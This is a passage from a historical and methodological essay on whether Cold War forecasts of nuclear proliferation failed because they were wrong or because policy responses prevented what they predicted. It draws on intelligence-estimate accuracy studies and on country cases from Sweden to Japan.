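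The general proof requires only that the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and that R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If we draw R inside a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal on which the forecast equals the outcome.

These assumptions fit nuclear weapons badly. Harel points out that election results are not continuous, since ten voters choosing between two candidates can produce only eleven vote shares. The number of nuclear-armed states is not continuous either. A bigger problem is that governments may ignore a danger until it passes some threshold. Suppose that any forecast of ten or more nuclear-armed states frightens governments into holding the total to seven, while any lower forecast leaves them complacent and the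 total reaches twelve. Then no public forecast can come true.

A forecaster may be unable to find a correct public forecast even where one exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's analysis must know how far people will believe the announcement, because the correct number changes with the degree of belief. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

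Kennedy wanted his forecast to fail, not to stay accurate after the public reacted to it. He described what he feared would happen "unless we are successful".

### What "unless" protects

If a doctor tells a patient that an infection will spread without antibiotics, and the patient takes them and recovers, the recovery doesn't prove the doctor wrong. It doesn't prove the doctor right either, because the patient may have had a cold. In the same way, a conditional forecast is neither refuted nor supported when its condition no longer holds. Doctors can test such predictions by comparing treated and untreated patients. No similar comparison is possible for the world of 1963, because governments acted and there is no second world in which they didn't.

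A forecaster who warns of proliferation can explain either outcome, by saying that governments ignored the warning if nuclear weapons spread and heeded it if they didn't. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) refers to the "spurious disconfirmation" that self-defeating predictions can produce, but a forecaster with a bad theory can dismiss any failed prediction as spurious.

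A forecast with a vague condition is easier to excuse as self-defeating. The Gilpatric Committee never said how much of its program would be enough, and Washington carried out only part of it. If the committee meant that only the whole program would work, its condition was never met and its forecast was wrong. If a fair part was enough, the forecast remains untested. The committee could have avoided this ambiguity by estimating the effect of a partial effort. It could also have predicted early signs that would appear before new policies had time to work, such as which governments would begin extracting plutonium within two years.

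The low number of nuclear-armed states is still some evidence against the forecasts. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Publishing a "strongly reflexive" prediction is enough to turn it from true to false, or from false to true. The outcome then can't test the theory behind it, because the outcome would be the same whether the theory was right or wrong. Publishing a "weakly reflexive" prediction only changes how likely it is to come true.

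Warnings of proliferation are at most weakly reflexive, since no speech could guarantee that India or Sweden would stay non-nuclear. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if nobody responds, a low count of nuclear states has a 5 percent chance if the forecasters are right about the danger and a 90 percent chance if they are wrong. A low count would then be strong evidence against them, by a ratio of 18 to 1. Now suppose governments do respond, and the response has an even chance of guaranteeing a low count and otherwise does nothing. The chances rise to about 52 percent and 95 percent, and the ratio falls to less than 2 to 1. So the more effective we think the response was, the weaker a low count is as evidence against the forecasters.

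Kopec also uses small imaginary elections to show that publishing a prediction can strengthen the evidence for a theory or reverse it, depending on who reacts and how. We therefore need to know what people did in response to Kennedy's warning, not just that they reacted.

### From a warning to a bomb not built

For a warning about proliferation to defeat itself, five things must be true:

1. People with the power to act heard the warning.
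2. The warning changed what they believed.
3. Their new beliefs changed policy.
4. The policy changed other governments' decisions.
5. Those governments would otherwise have built nuclear weapons.

Buck's definition of a reflexive prediction, as Harel reports it, contains much of this. Buck required that the prediction's truth depend on whether it was made public, that people hold the relevant beliefs because it was published, and that they act on those beliefs. He also required something abnormal or unexpected about the publication or its effects. In his example, the wheat farmers who hear the forecast also decide what to plant. American officials heard Kennedy's warning, but other countries' cabinets decided whether to build bombs, so the warning could change American policy without changing any foreign government's decision.

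The second step depends on whether officials believe they can stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as well as on how large they think the danger is. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that before the Gilpatric Committee most American policymakers regretted the spread but thought they could do little about it. Their efforts against the French program had brought them only mistrust and hostility. He credits the committee with helping to change that attitude. If he is right, the committee may have contributed most by persuading officials that prevention was possible. A frightening forecast alone could have encouraged the spread, since officials who think it is inevitable may prefer to arm their friends first.

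American archives can help with the first four steps, but the fifth depends on what foreign governments wanted. Kopec observes that a prediction does not fulfill itself if the event would have happened anyway. By the same reasoning, a warning does not defeat itself if the event was never going to happen. If no Norwegian government was going to build a bomb, then Kennedy's warning did not prevent one, even if a complete set of documents links his press conference to Norway's signature on the NPT.

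Harel wants a test that avoids such counterfactuals, because nobody can observe what would have happened. He suggests asking whether the theory made correct predictions before anyone reacted to it. If an economist's method predicted wheat prices well until farmers started to believe it, their reaction probably explains its later failures, but their reaction doesn't excuse a method that never worked.

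In the nuclear case, the theory to check is Healey's that countries able to build a bomb eventually build one. The agencies' 1963 view that Canada had chosen not to build one already counted against this theory.

Harel's test is useful, but it doesn't entirely remove the need to ask what would have happened if people hadn't reacted to the forecast. A theory may work for fifteen years and then stop working for an unrelated reason, such as a change in costs, just as people begin to react to it. Their reaction might have been enough to defeat the forecast, but the forecast would have failed anyway.

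### Dividing up the error

The same warning could have prevented a Swedish bomb and been wrong about an Italian one, so it makes more sense to ask how much of the gap between the forecast and the outcome was due to prevention and how much to error.

Let F be the number of nuclear-armed states in the forecast and O the number observed. Let C be the number there would have been with no policy response, and W the number with no warning but with whatever response would have come anyway. Then:

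F − O = (F − C) + (C − W) + (W − O)

C and W cancel out, so the equation is true whatever their values. The first term, F − C, is the forecasting error. The second, C − W, is the effect of the response that would have happened without the warning, and the third, W − O, is the effect of the response caused by the warning. The table gives three invented cases.

| Invented case | F | C | W | O | Forecasting error | Response anyway | Owed to the warning |
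|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture | 15 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The forecast was simply wrong | 15 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The warning did everything | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

All three cases have the same forecast and the same outcome. In the mixed case, crediting the warning with preventing eight arsenals overstates its effect fourfold, and saying the forecasters were wrong by eight doubles their error. Kennedy forecast fifteen or twenty nuclear states by 1975, which leaves a gap of between eight and fourteen states to explain, depending on which figure we use and whether we count India.

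Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a similar division for computer models that influence the people whose behavior they predict. They split a model's error into its error under existing conditions and the change in error caused by using the model. Kennedy's case needs a third part because others were already pushing for much the same policies.

C should include the effects of alliances and policies that already existed when the forecaster spoke. In 1962, for example, McNamara presented "flexible response", a NATO strategy that called for stronger conventional forces and more flexible nuclear plans. Gavin argues that the strategy was partly a way to reassure West Germany so that it would not want its own bomb. If Gavin is right, that effort was under way before Kennedy's press conference. An analyst who leaves it out will set C too high and make the forecast look better than it was.

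W depends on what we count as the warning. If we count only the Gilpatric report, W is probably close to O, because the treaty probably did not depend on the report. If we count all the official and public alarm since 1957, W could be much higher. A historian can therefore think that the fear of proliferation made a great difference even though the report made little.

The last term can also be negative. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who cooperate when a common good is in danger, from "trackers", who cooperate only if they expect others to. A forecast that many countries will get the bomb might lead Washington to act like a hermit and try to stop them. It might also lead a tracker government to conclude that its neighbors will arm and that it should too. If a warning stops three countries and encourages one, W − O is only two.

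The date matters too. A government that postpones its bomb from 1970 to 1980 counts as a success in 1975 but not in 1985.

### Evidence for each part

The forecasting error is probably large if many of the listed countries had no weapons program and no powerful group that wanted one. The same is likely if governments decided against a bomb before anyone pressed them, since later pressure can't explain an earlier decision. But a government may give up its plans because it expects pressure. Miller's *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015) argues that from the 1970s a credible threat of American sanctions deterred countries within the US sphere. In his view, the sanctions the United States did impose usually failed because the threat had already stopped the governments that sanctions could stop. A decision to give up without visible pressure in 1978 is therefore weaker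 evidence of forecasting error than the same decision in 1958.

Secret forecasts help because the public and foreign governments could not react to them. If analysts wrote a low number in secret, assumed no new policy and turned out to be right, C was probably close to O. The intelligence estimate of June 1963, which forecast about six nuclear-armed states in 1973, seems to fit, but it may have assumed that American efforts would hold the number down. Its forecast for Israel, for example, depended on outside pressure. One correct estimate may also be luck, so a series of them would be better evidence.

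Another approach is to compare countries the United States could influence with countries it could not. Merton used this method on the claim that American unions had to exclude Black workers because they were strikebreakers. He thought the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, and he pointed out that the strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers.

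For nuclear weapons, we can compare countries that were equally able to build a bomb but differed in how much pressure Washington could put on them. If the countries it could pressure least built bombs much more often, American policy probably held back the others. If most of those countries also went without, the forecasters probably overestimated the demand. This comparison is likely to exaggerate the effect of pressure, because countries outside American influence usually lacked American protection too, which gave them more reason to want a bomb. Soviet allies are a poor comparison because Moscow was holding them back.

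If a policy began before the warning, or a government had its own reasons to act, that is evidence that the response would have come anyway. Ireland was promoting a non-proliferation agreement at the United Nations years before Kennedy's press conference. Gromyko would have feared a West German bomb without an American forecast, and China's test would have alarmed Washington whatever McNamara had written.

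The effect of the warning is the hardest to isolate. The warning must come first, followed by a change in American policy toward a particular country and then a change in that country's plans. The evidence would be stronger if officials cited the forecast as their reason, and if countries named in it received more attention than similar countries that were not. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes the same difficulty with market prices that may influence the events they predict. To separate a price's influence from that of other news, researchers need either a natural experiment, in which something moves the price without changing the underlying facts, or statistical methods that they do not yet have.

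McNamara's memorandum of February 1963 may contain a small natural experiment. His list named Australia and South Africa but not Canada and Italy, apparently through careless updating. If American officials then paid more attention to Australia than to Italy, the list may have been the reason. But four countries are too few to prove much, and they differed in many other ways.

### A case where the prevention is easier to measure

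In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their model, the world had lost about two-thirds of its 1980 ozone by 2065.

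Scientists can have more confidence in this counterfactual than in one about nuclear weapons. They can measure the gases in the air and test the chemistry in a laboratory, and forecasts do not change how ozone reacts. The main assumption they must make about human behavior is how much CFC production would have grown. A counterfactual about nuclear weapons would require assumptions about what a dozen or more cabinets would have decided.

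Even so, the simulation estimates only the combined effect of limiting CFCs, the equivalent of C − O. It can't separate the effect of the 1974 warning from that of the response that would have come anyway after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

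## Did the forecasts overstate how many governments wanted the bomb?

The best place to look for the forecasting error, F − C, is in the secret forecasts of the American intelligence agencies.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked those forecasts against what each country did. He took the seven estimates that the agencies wrote between 1957 and 1966, identified their judgments about each country's present or future nuclear intentions, and converted each judgment into a probability. He scored a judgment as correct if the agencies gave better than even odds to something that happened within the forecast period, normally ten years, or worse than even odds to something that didn't. To determine what happened, he used a list by the political scientists Singh and Way of which countries pursued nuclear weapons and when.

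He set aside about a fifth of the judgments because the agencies had used words such as "could" or "might", which are as vague as Kennedy's "may". The agencies got about 80 percent of the remaining 199 right.

They did much worse in the 1950s than in the 1960s. The table uses figures from Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable judgments | 43 | 156 |
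| Share correct | 49% | 87% |
| Judgments that a country wanted or would seek the bomb | 32 | 51 |
| Share of these correct | 44% | 84% |
| Judgments that a country did not or would not | 11 | 105 |
| Share of these correct | 64% | 88% |

In 1957 and 1958, three-quarters of the agencies' testable judgments pointed toward a bomb, and most of those were wrong. From 1960 on, two-thirds pointed away from one. The agencies also became better at judging when to be certain. In the two early estimates, six of the 14 claims they treated as certain turned out to be true, compared with 29 of 31 in the later ones.

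Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures. In 1958 they had asked embassies and spies for more reporting on particular countries. After allowing for differences such as alliances and nuclear power programs, he found that accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for those countries and 14 for the rest. The agencies' score for the countries they had singled out improved from 0.52 to 0.065 on a standard scale for probability forecasts, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says fifty-fifty scores 0.25.

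Other explanations fit less well. The forecasts had improved by September 1960, before Kennedy, who took more interest in proliferation than Eisenhower had, became president. American spy satellites were flying by then, but they photographed nuclear sites in countries such as China, India and Israel, while the forecasts improved mainly for Japan and American allies in Europe. The agencies used slightly more vague language in the 1950s, so the later forecasts didn't improve by becoming vaguer.

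The low score for the 1950s depends on only two estimates, and the judgments in them were hardly independent. Analysts who misunderstood what European governments wanted would have been wrong about half a dozen countries at once, which seems to be roughly what happened. Miller names seven countries that the agencies wrongly suspected at least twice in the 1950s and later judged much more accurately: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. The next table gives the results for the whole period.

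| Country | Testable judgments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 20 | 80% |
| Japan | 20 | 80% |
| India | 18 | 83% |
| China | 15 | 87% |
| Sweden | 13 | 85% |
| Canada | 12 | 67% |
| Israel | 11 | 82% |
| Italy | 10 | 70% |
| Netherlands | 7 | 57% |
| Belgium | 6 | 50% |
| Australia | 5 | 60% |
| Switzerland | 5 | 100% |
| Norway | 4 | 100% |
| South Africa | 3 | 33% |

By 1960, therefore, the agencies had stopped expecting a wave of new nuclear states, while Kennedy was telling television viewers to expect ten, fifteen or twenty. They kept that view as the public warnings grew louder. In October 1964 they judged a Swedish bomb less likely than not. The next year, Time wrote that Sweden had no overriding moral or political objection to nuclear weapons and was "advancing swiftly toward the bomb-making stage".

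### Did the agencies take American pressure for granted?

The agencies' low numbers say little about C if they simply assumed that American pressure would continue.

The September 1960 estimate is the hardest to explain this way. The agencies got 33 of its 36 testable judgments right, and its ten-year horizon ended in 1970, the year the NPT came into force. In 1960 and 1961 they explained West Germany's likely restraint by its treaty promises, its fear of the Soviet reaction and its domestic politics. They did not mention American opposition as a reason until 1963 for West Germany and 1966 for Japan.

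But Miller counts the omission as a flaw in the agencies' reasoning, which makes the 1960 estimate weaker evidence than its score suggests. If American opposition helped hold West Germany back, the agencies left out one of the causes of the outcome they correctly predicted, and their forecast might have been wrong without that opposition.

Washington was openly working for a treaty by January 1966, when the agencies completed NIE 4-66, *The Likelihood of Further Nuclear Proliferation* (1966). The agencies still expected only India to start a weapons program in the next several years. According to Lavoy, they thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were most likely to want nuclear weapons over the following decade, but that all three would need "substantial outside help". They called Israel a serious contender and believed it had stockpiled enough uninspected uranium for a few weapons.

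The agencies also described a "snowball effect", in which a bomb in India or Israel would probably lead Pakistan and Egypt to seek one. A year earlier, the Gilpatric Committee had extended the sequence to West Germany and other European countries. The agencies' version was about half right, since Pakistan followed India but Egypt did not follow Israel, which had its first bomb the year after the estimate. South Africa needed less help than the agencies thought and built its six weapons itself.

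Historians disagree about the main prediction, that India would build a bomb. The Wilson Center's archive says in its summary of NIE 4-66 that the agencies overestimated the likelihood, since India did not produce a bomb within a few years. Lavoy writes that India had by then been running a covert program for more than a decade. Whether the forecast was wrong depends largely on whether one counts research that would make a bomb possible or only a decision to build one.

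In 1966 the agencies thought the superpowers might restrain countries such as India or Israel by cutting off aid, but they warned that neither superpower might be ready to put non-proliferation ahead of its other goals. They still predicted very little spread, apparently without assuming a vigorous American policy.

### Reading intentions from reactors

Jonas Schneider compared twelve American assessments, written between 1957 and 1991, with the number of countries that went on to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Eight were much too high, three were slightly too low, and in one the errors canceled out. He and Miller largely agree about the 1960s, since all three of the low estimates were among the five from that decade. Their overall findings seem to conflict because Schneider judged totals and covered another 25 years.

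Schneider argues that analysts overestimated proliferation when they didn't know what a government wanted. They usually knew about its reactors, laboratories and engineers, so they judged its intentions by those. As a result, their forecasts included countries that didn't want a bomb. The forecasts also made a bomb seem closer than it was, because owning the equipment is much easier than running a successful weapons program.

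The theory explains why the estimates improved in the 1960s. Most of the suspects then were Western countries. Several hosted American troops, and many had officials who talked freely to American diplomats. Once the agencies had better information about what these governments intended, they stopped treating their growing nuclear industries as a sign of interest in weapons. India, where the agencies had fewer sources, was the exception. Schneider admits that he can't observe how the analysts reached their conclusions, because most of their working papers are still secret. He also says that the overestimates remain after he controls for warnings that prevented what they predicted, but he doesn't explain how he controlled for them.

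The agencies came to much the same view of their own work in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1985), a secret National Intelligence Council review that examined why so little proliferation had followed decades of alarming estimates. The analysts had always acknowledged that politics and economics mattered as much as technology. But they couldn't say how these factors would affect a government's choice, so they fell back on "straight line projections" of when a country would have enough material for a bomb. This gave proliferation "an air of technological inevitability", as if a government with most of the ingredients for a bomb would eventually decide to build one.

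The council's main explanation was that governments in developing countries had weaker reasons to want a bomb than the agencies had thought. It also found that the projections of capability had been wrong. In the early 1970s, when oil was expensive, forecasters expected dozens of developing countries to have power reactors by the 1990s. Oil prices then steadied and fell, and by 1983 only eight of these countries had built or started building one. This part of the error came from misjudging energy prices and had little to do with secret intentions or American diplomacy.

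Even the reactors that countries did build led to fewer weapons programs than one might expect. *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017) reports Miller's finding that, of the more than fifteen countries that have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened in 1954, only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began after starting a nuclear energy program. New power stations would therefore have given forecasters little warning of most of the other weapons programs.

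The council thought weak demand was only part of the explanation. It also gave some credit to American leverage over countries that depended on the United States for their defense, to limits on nuclear exports, and to a growing international norm against the bomb. It thought the most important effect of these obstacles was delay. While a program was stalled, finance ministries, rival agencies and skeptical generals had time to turn against it. If that is right, the effects of policy and weak demand can't be fully separated.

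According to research described in Good Authority, a political science publication, underestimates of countries' nuclear progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. This seems to point the other way, but it concerns how far countries had got, not how many would try. An analyst can name too many suspects and still be slow to notice what the real ones are doing, as the agencies were with Israel.

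### Was there ever much demand?

Some scholars go further and argue that few governments ever wanted the bomb badly enough to build it. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, sees forgoing nuclear weapons as ordinary self-interest. In his view, the weapons are useless for almost every military purpose, so they appeal mainly to the few leaders who are "paranoid and power-mad".

Hymans also thinks outsiders exaggerate how easily most countries could build a bomb. He counts seventeen projects in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to producing one. The first seven all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the next ten did, and they took about seventeen years. He blames the slowdown mainly on rulers who interfered with their own scientists. He gives the NPT only limited credit, because until the early 1990s its inspections were too weak to have caused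 so much failure.

The first argument does not easily explain Britain and France, whose elected leaders built nuclear weapons for what they thought were sound reasons. Hymans says that people increasingly see such projects as paranoid, but the treaty and the diplomacy around it may have helped change their minds. His second argument hardly applies to the industrial countries on the 1963 lists. Canada and Sweden had the professional, independent scientists that he considers the key to success. His own evidence suggests that they would probably have built a bomb within a decade or so if their governments had wanted one.

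The political scientist John Mueller argues more broadly in his 2010 book *Atomic Obsession* that nuclear weapons have brought their owners little benefit at great expense, and that most governments that considered them came to the same conclusion. The best reply is that a lot of governments did consider them. Schneider counts 40 to 50 countries with the industry and skills to develop a bomb, and says that about 35 of these took at least some steps toward one and ten finished.

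Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, uses similar figures to argue that the bomb has little natural appeal. He counts at most 39 countries that ever engaged in relevant nuclear activity, only a fifth of United Nations members. But most of the other members could not have built a bomb even if they had wanted to. Among countries that could, a clear majority showed some interest.

The answer depends on whether "wanted" means studying a bomb or deciding to build one. Many governments paid scientists to study a bomb, but Hymans's count of seventeen projects over the whole nuclear age suggests that few leaderships made a firm decision to produce one. Kennedy's forecast required eleven to sixteen new countries to build a bomb by 1975, and the small number of such decisions is enough to make that unlikely. However, the many governments that looked into a bomb and stopped are also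 the ones that outside pressure could have influenced.

Pelopidas thinks the word "proliferation" misled people. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961, borrowing it from biology, where it describes cells that multiply on their own and sometimes become a cancer. Experts who thought in these terms expected each bomb to lead to more. Of the countries that surprised them, they remembered those that built a bomb and forgot the larger number that gave up.

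The dates don't fit this argument very well. The agencies made their worst forecasts in 1957 and 1958, when they were still writing about "fourth countries", and their forecasts were much better by 1963, when they put "proliferation" in the title of an estimate. Pelopidas concedes that the metaphor was only one source of the belief. In an earlier version of the argument, *On Fatalism in Nuclear Proliferation Studies* (2010), he writes that the 1957 estimate listed about ten countries expected to get the bomb within ten years. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), those countries only had the potential to produce one.

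Egypt is Pelopidas's best example against the idea of a chain reaction. It gave up its nuclear ambitions around the start of the 1970s, after it had lost a war to Israel and learned more about Israel's nuclear program than it knew in the 1950s. This is good evidence that countries don't automatically build a bomb because a rival has one, but poor evidence that demand was low, because the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons and, as Lavoy relates, both had refused.

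Etel Solingen, another political scientist, argues in her 2007 book *Nuclear Logics* that demand for nuclear weapons varies with how leaders stay in power. In her account, leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would put both at risk, while leaders who keep their economies closed have less to lose. The National Intelligence Council saw a similar motive in Brazil and Argentina, whose governments were deep in debt and did not want to look irresponsible to foreign lenders. But a country that builds a bomb loses its markets only if other governments are prepared to punish it. That willingness was partly a result of non-proliferation policy, so Solingen's explanation supports both the view that demand was low and the view that pressure worked. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the strongest East Asian cases, also risked losing American protection.

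### Canada, Italy and Switzerland

Forecasts in the 1960s that included a Canadian bomb were mistaken. Canada had helped Britain and the United States develop the bomb during the Second World War, but in December 1945 its minister C. D. Howe told Parliament that the government had no intention of making its own. Later governments kept to that decision, although Canada could have tested a weapon sooner than almost any other country on McNamara's list. American protection probably made the choice easier, but the policy was in place long before Kennedy's warnings.

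The Italian government showed more interest. In 1957 and 1958 the Italian, French and West German defense ministers agreed to work together on nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, American agencies knew about the cooperation but were unsure whether it would go beyond missiles. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear cooperation after he returned to power in France in 1958. Italy then looked for a role in NATO's nuclear arrangements, accepting American missiles and supporting the MLF. It signed the NPT in 1969.

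American policy mattered in Italy, because a share in NATO's weapons was an alternative to an Italian bomb. But a French president had closed off the European route to a bomb five years before Kennedy's press conference, and McNamara rated Italian interest as low. So Italy is also mostly a case of forecasting error, though there is some doubt about what its government would have done if NATO had offered it nothing.

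Switzerland is harder to reconcile with the argument that nobody wanted the bomb. In July 1958 the Swiss government declared that its army should have nuclear weapons, and in 1962 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban them. McNamara nevertheless rated Swiss interest as low. His rating conflicted with the government's stated position, but he was right about what it would do, since Switzerland studied the question for years and never started building a weapon.

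Switzerland was neutral, so the United States had no alliance it could threaten to withdraw. *India headed U.S. list of countries likely to reject NPT* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports from declassified papers that American officials were still worried in 1966, when they included Switzerland in an outer group of countries with possible nuclear ambitions. The Swiss signed the treaty in 1969. By then their government had gone eleven years without acting on its declaration, which suggests that it never wanted the bomb very much. Without a treaty, though, it would have had little reason to give up the option formally, and a nuclear-armed Germany or Sweden might have revived its interest.

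### Sweden

Sweden came closer to building a bomb than the other three. Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, its military leaders asked the new defense research agency for a report on nuclear weapons, according to Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. Johan Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that by the late 1950s the Swedes had worked out how to design an implosion bomb, what the plutonium and the weapons would cost, and how they would use them.

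In 1958 the Swedish government prohibited research on making nuclear weapons but allowed research on defending against them. The two overlap a great deal, since defending against a bomb requires knowing how it works. Bergenäs therefore finds it hard to say exactly when the weapons program ended. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, dates the retreat to the mid-1960s. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968, seven weeks after it opened for signature.

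One reading is that Sweden decided against the bomb through long internal debate. Physics Today gives much of the credit to Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, who at first favored a Swedish bomb but changed his mind after about a decade of study and discussion with military, foreign policy and nuclear experts. On this account, the American agencies were right to report in 1960 that Sweden had no plan to build nuclear weapons, and Time was wrong in 1965 to describe it as hurrying toward them.

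The other reading gives the United States a larger role. According to Miller's appendix, Sweden had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States by 1957. American technology came with inspections, but buying it was cheaper than completing an independent Swedish system that could have produced plutonium without foreign inspectors. Although Sweden was officially neutral, its military leaders expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked, which weakened the case for a Swedish deterrent. In *Atomic Bombast*, Cole finds that international, domestic and cultural influences all played a part.

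It is hard to choose between these readings on timing alone, because the American agreement and Erlander's change of mind both date from the 1950s. But the cooperation agreement and the hope of American help already existed in 1963, so if they had made a Swedish bomb unlikely, Kennedy was wrong to expect one under either reading.

The main doubt is about what happened after 1963. Sweden kept open the option of building a bomb through years of negotiation and gave it up when there was a treaty to sign. If the talks had collapsed, its government might have come under pressure to decide whether to build one, as the agencies had predicted, with most of the research already done.

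## How much did American pressure and the treaty hold back?

Weak demand accounts for much of the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome, but several governments kept the option of building a bomb open well into the 1960s, and American policy could have tipped their decisions. Let O be the actual number of nuclear-armed states, C the number there would have been without the whole response, and W the number there would have been without the warning. The effect of the whole response is C − O. Of that, C − W would have come without the warning, and W − O is due to it.

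Opinions differ widely on how much proliferation American pressure prevented. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) lists West Germany, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan as allies or friends that Washington coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programs. But the political theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote that if countries feel insecure and believe a bomb would help, American opposition "will not prevail" (quoted in *Rethinking the Bomb*, 2019).

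### How the tools were meant to work

If the United States promises to respond to an attack on Japan, Japan gains less safety from building its own nuclear weapons. This only works if the ally believes the promise, which became harder once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, because a president who defended West Germany would risk a nuclear attack on the United States. Stationing American troops in allied countries made the promise more believable, since an invader would have to fight them from the start.

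A threat to withdraw troops or aid gives a country more to lose by building a bomb, but only if it receives one or the other. The threat can also backfire, because an ally that expects the Americans to leave anyway has a strong reason to arm itself. Gerzhoy (2015) therefore argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that the threat must come with an assurance that protection will continue if the ally complies, and that it works only on an ally that depends heavily on its protector.

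Cooperation with Moscow was meant to stop countries from playing one superpower against the other. It also reassured each superpower that the other would not let its allies acquire nuclear weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that both superpowers had learned from France and China how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be.

The treaty was supposed to help governments that would go without a bomb if their rivals did too. Suppose a government rates the outcomes, on an invented scale, at 3 if neither it nor its rival has the bomb, 2 if only it does, 1 if both do and 0 if only the rival does. If it thinks the rival will abstain with probability p, abstaining is worth 3p and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so abstaining is better when p is above one half. A treaty with inspections can raise p above one half even if neither government's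 preferences change.

In July 1965 Hughes and his analysts thought Israel and Egypt might be in this position. They saw a good chance that both would sign a treaty if each were certain the other would. But if a government most wants to be the only one with a bomb, and we value that outcome at 4, arming is worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p it gets from abstaining. Someone has to force such a government to abstain. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers had the means to do that only because most countries complied willingly.

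### West Germany

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised only that West Germany would not make atomic weapons on its own territory, which left open making them elsewhere with partners. After newspapers reported in 1956 that the Pentagon was considering large troop cuts, Adenauer began looking for a way to get the bomb through European cooperation, which led to the short-lived agreements with France and Italy.

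In January 1963, West German Chancellor Konrad Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle, who wanted a Europe less dependent on Washington. The Kennedy administration threatened to pull American forces out of Europe. The West German parliament then added a preamble to the friendship treaty that reaffirmed the country's ties to NATO, and in August West Germany signed the test ban treaty. Gerzhoy sees this as part of a longer pattern, in which American threats and assurances together kept West Germany from building a bomb between 1954 and 1969.

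Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the argument convincing. It explains why West Germany took an interest in the bomb even though it had a formal treaty guarantee and hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons. Theories based on reassurance alone cannot explain this. Such interest was not unusual, since by Gerzhoy's count 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

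However, it is hard to tell which American threats were about the bomb. The United States was spending more abroad than it could comfortably afford, and its Treasury wanted to cut the cost of overseas bases for that reason alone. McNamara pledged to cut that cost by a third. Washington also pressed allies that hosted American troops to offset the cost by buying American weapons. A German minister who heard that the troops might go home could reasonably have concluded that buying more American equipment would keep them there.

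West Germany's resistance to the treaty is also poor evidence that it wanted a bomb. Hughes's analysts gave two other reasons for the resistance. The government feared that East Germany would sign too and gain some international recognition, and it saw its own signature as one of the few things it could offer Moscow in exchange for progress on reunification. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister in the late 1960s, compared the treaty to Versailles. Willy Brandt became chancellor at the head of a new coalition in October 1969, and his government signed five weeks later, although American pressure had not changed much.

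Some of the American response may have made a German bomb more likely. Miller notes that Johnson seems to have weakened the assurances to West Germany and revived its interest in nuclear weapons by giving up the MLF. The MLF was the main obstacle to a treaty with Moscow, so the United States had to unsettle the West Germans to get a treaty meant largely to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons.

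West Germany never started a nuclear weapons program, and it had its own reasons to hold back, above all fear of how the Soviet Union would react. American pressure probably helped keep it from reconsidering. But the sharpest American threats, in 1963, were aimed as much at de Gaulle's influence as at a German bomb, and they had little to do with Kennedy's forecast of fifteen or twenty-five nuclear powers.

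### Japan

In late 1964, soon after China's test, Japan's new prime minister, Eisaku Satō, told the American ambassador that it was only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons if others did. In January 1965 Johnson assured him that Japan could rely on the American deterrent. In December 1967 Satō told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country.

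Satō's cabinet research office commissioned a secret study from a group of academics, who finished one part in 1968 and the other in January 1970. They concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs without great difficulty, but that a force able to deter China or the Soviet Union would cost a great deal. Japan's people and industry were also so concentrated that a few enemy bombs could destroy the country. The academics advised against building an arsenal, which they expected would also alarm Japan's neighbors, damage relations with Washington and divide the public. In 1969 a foreign ministry planning paper recommended that Japan go without a bomb for the time being but keep the technical and economic ability to build one.

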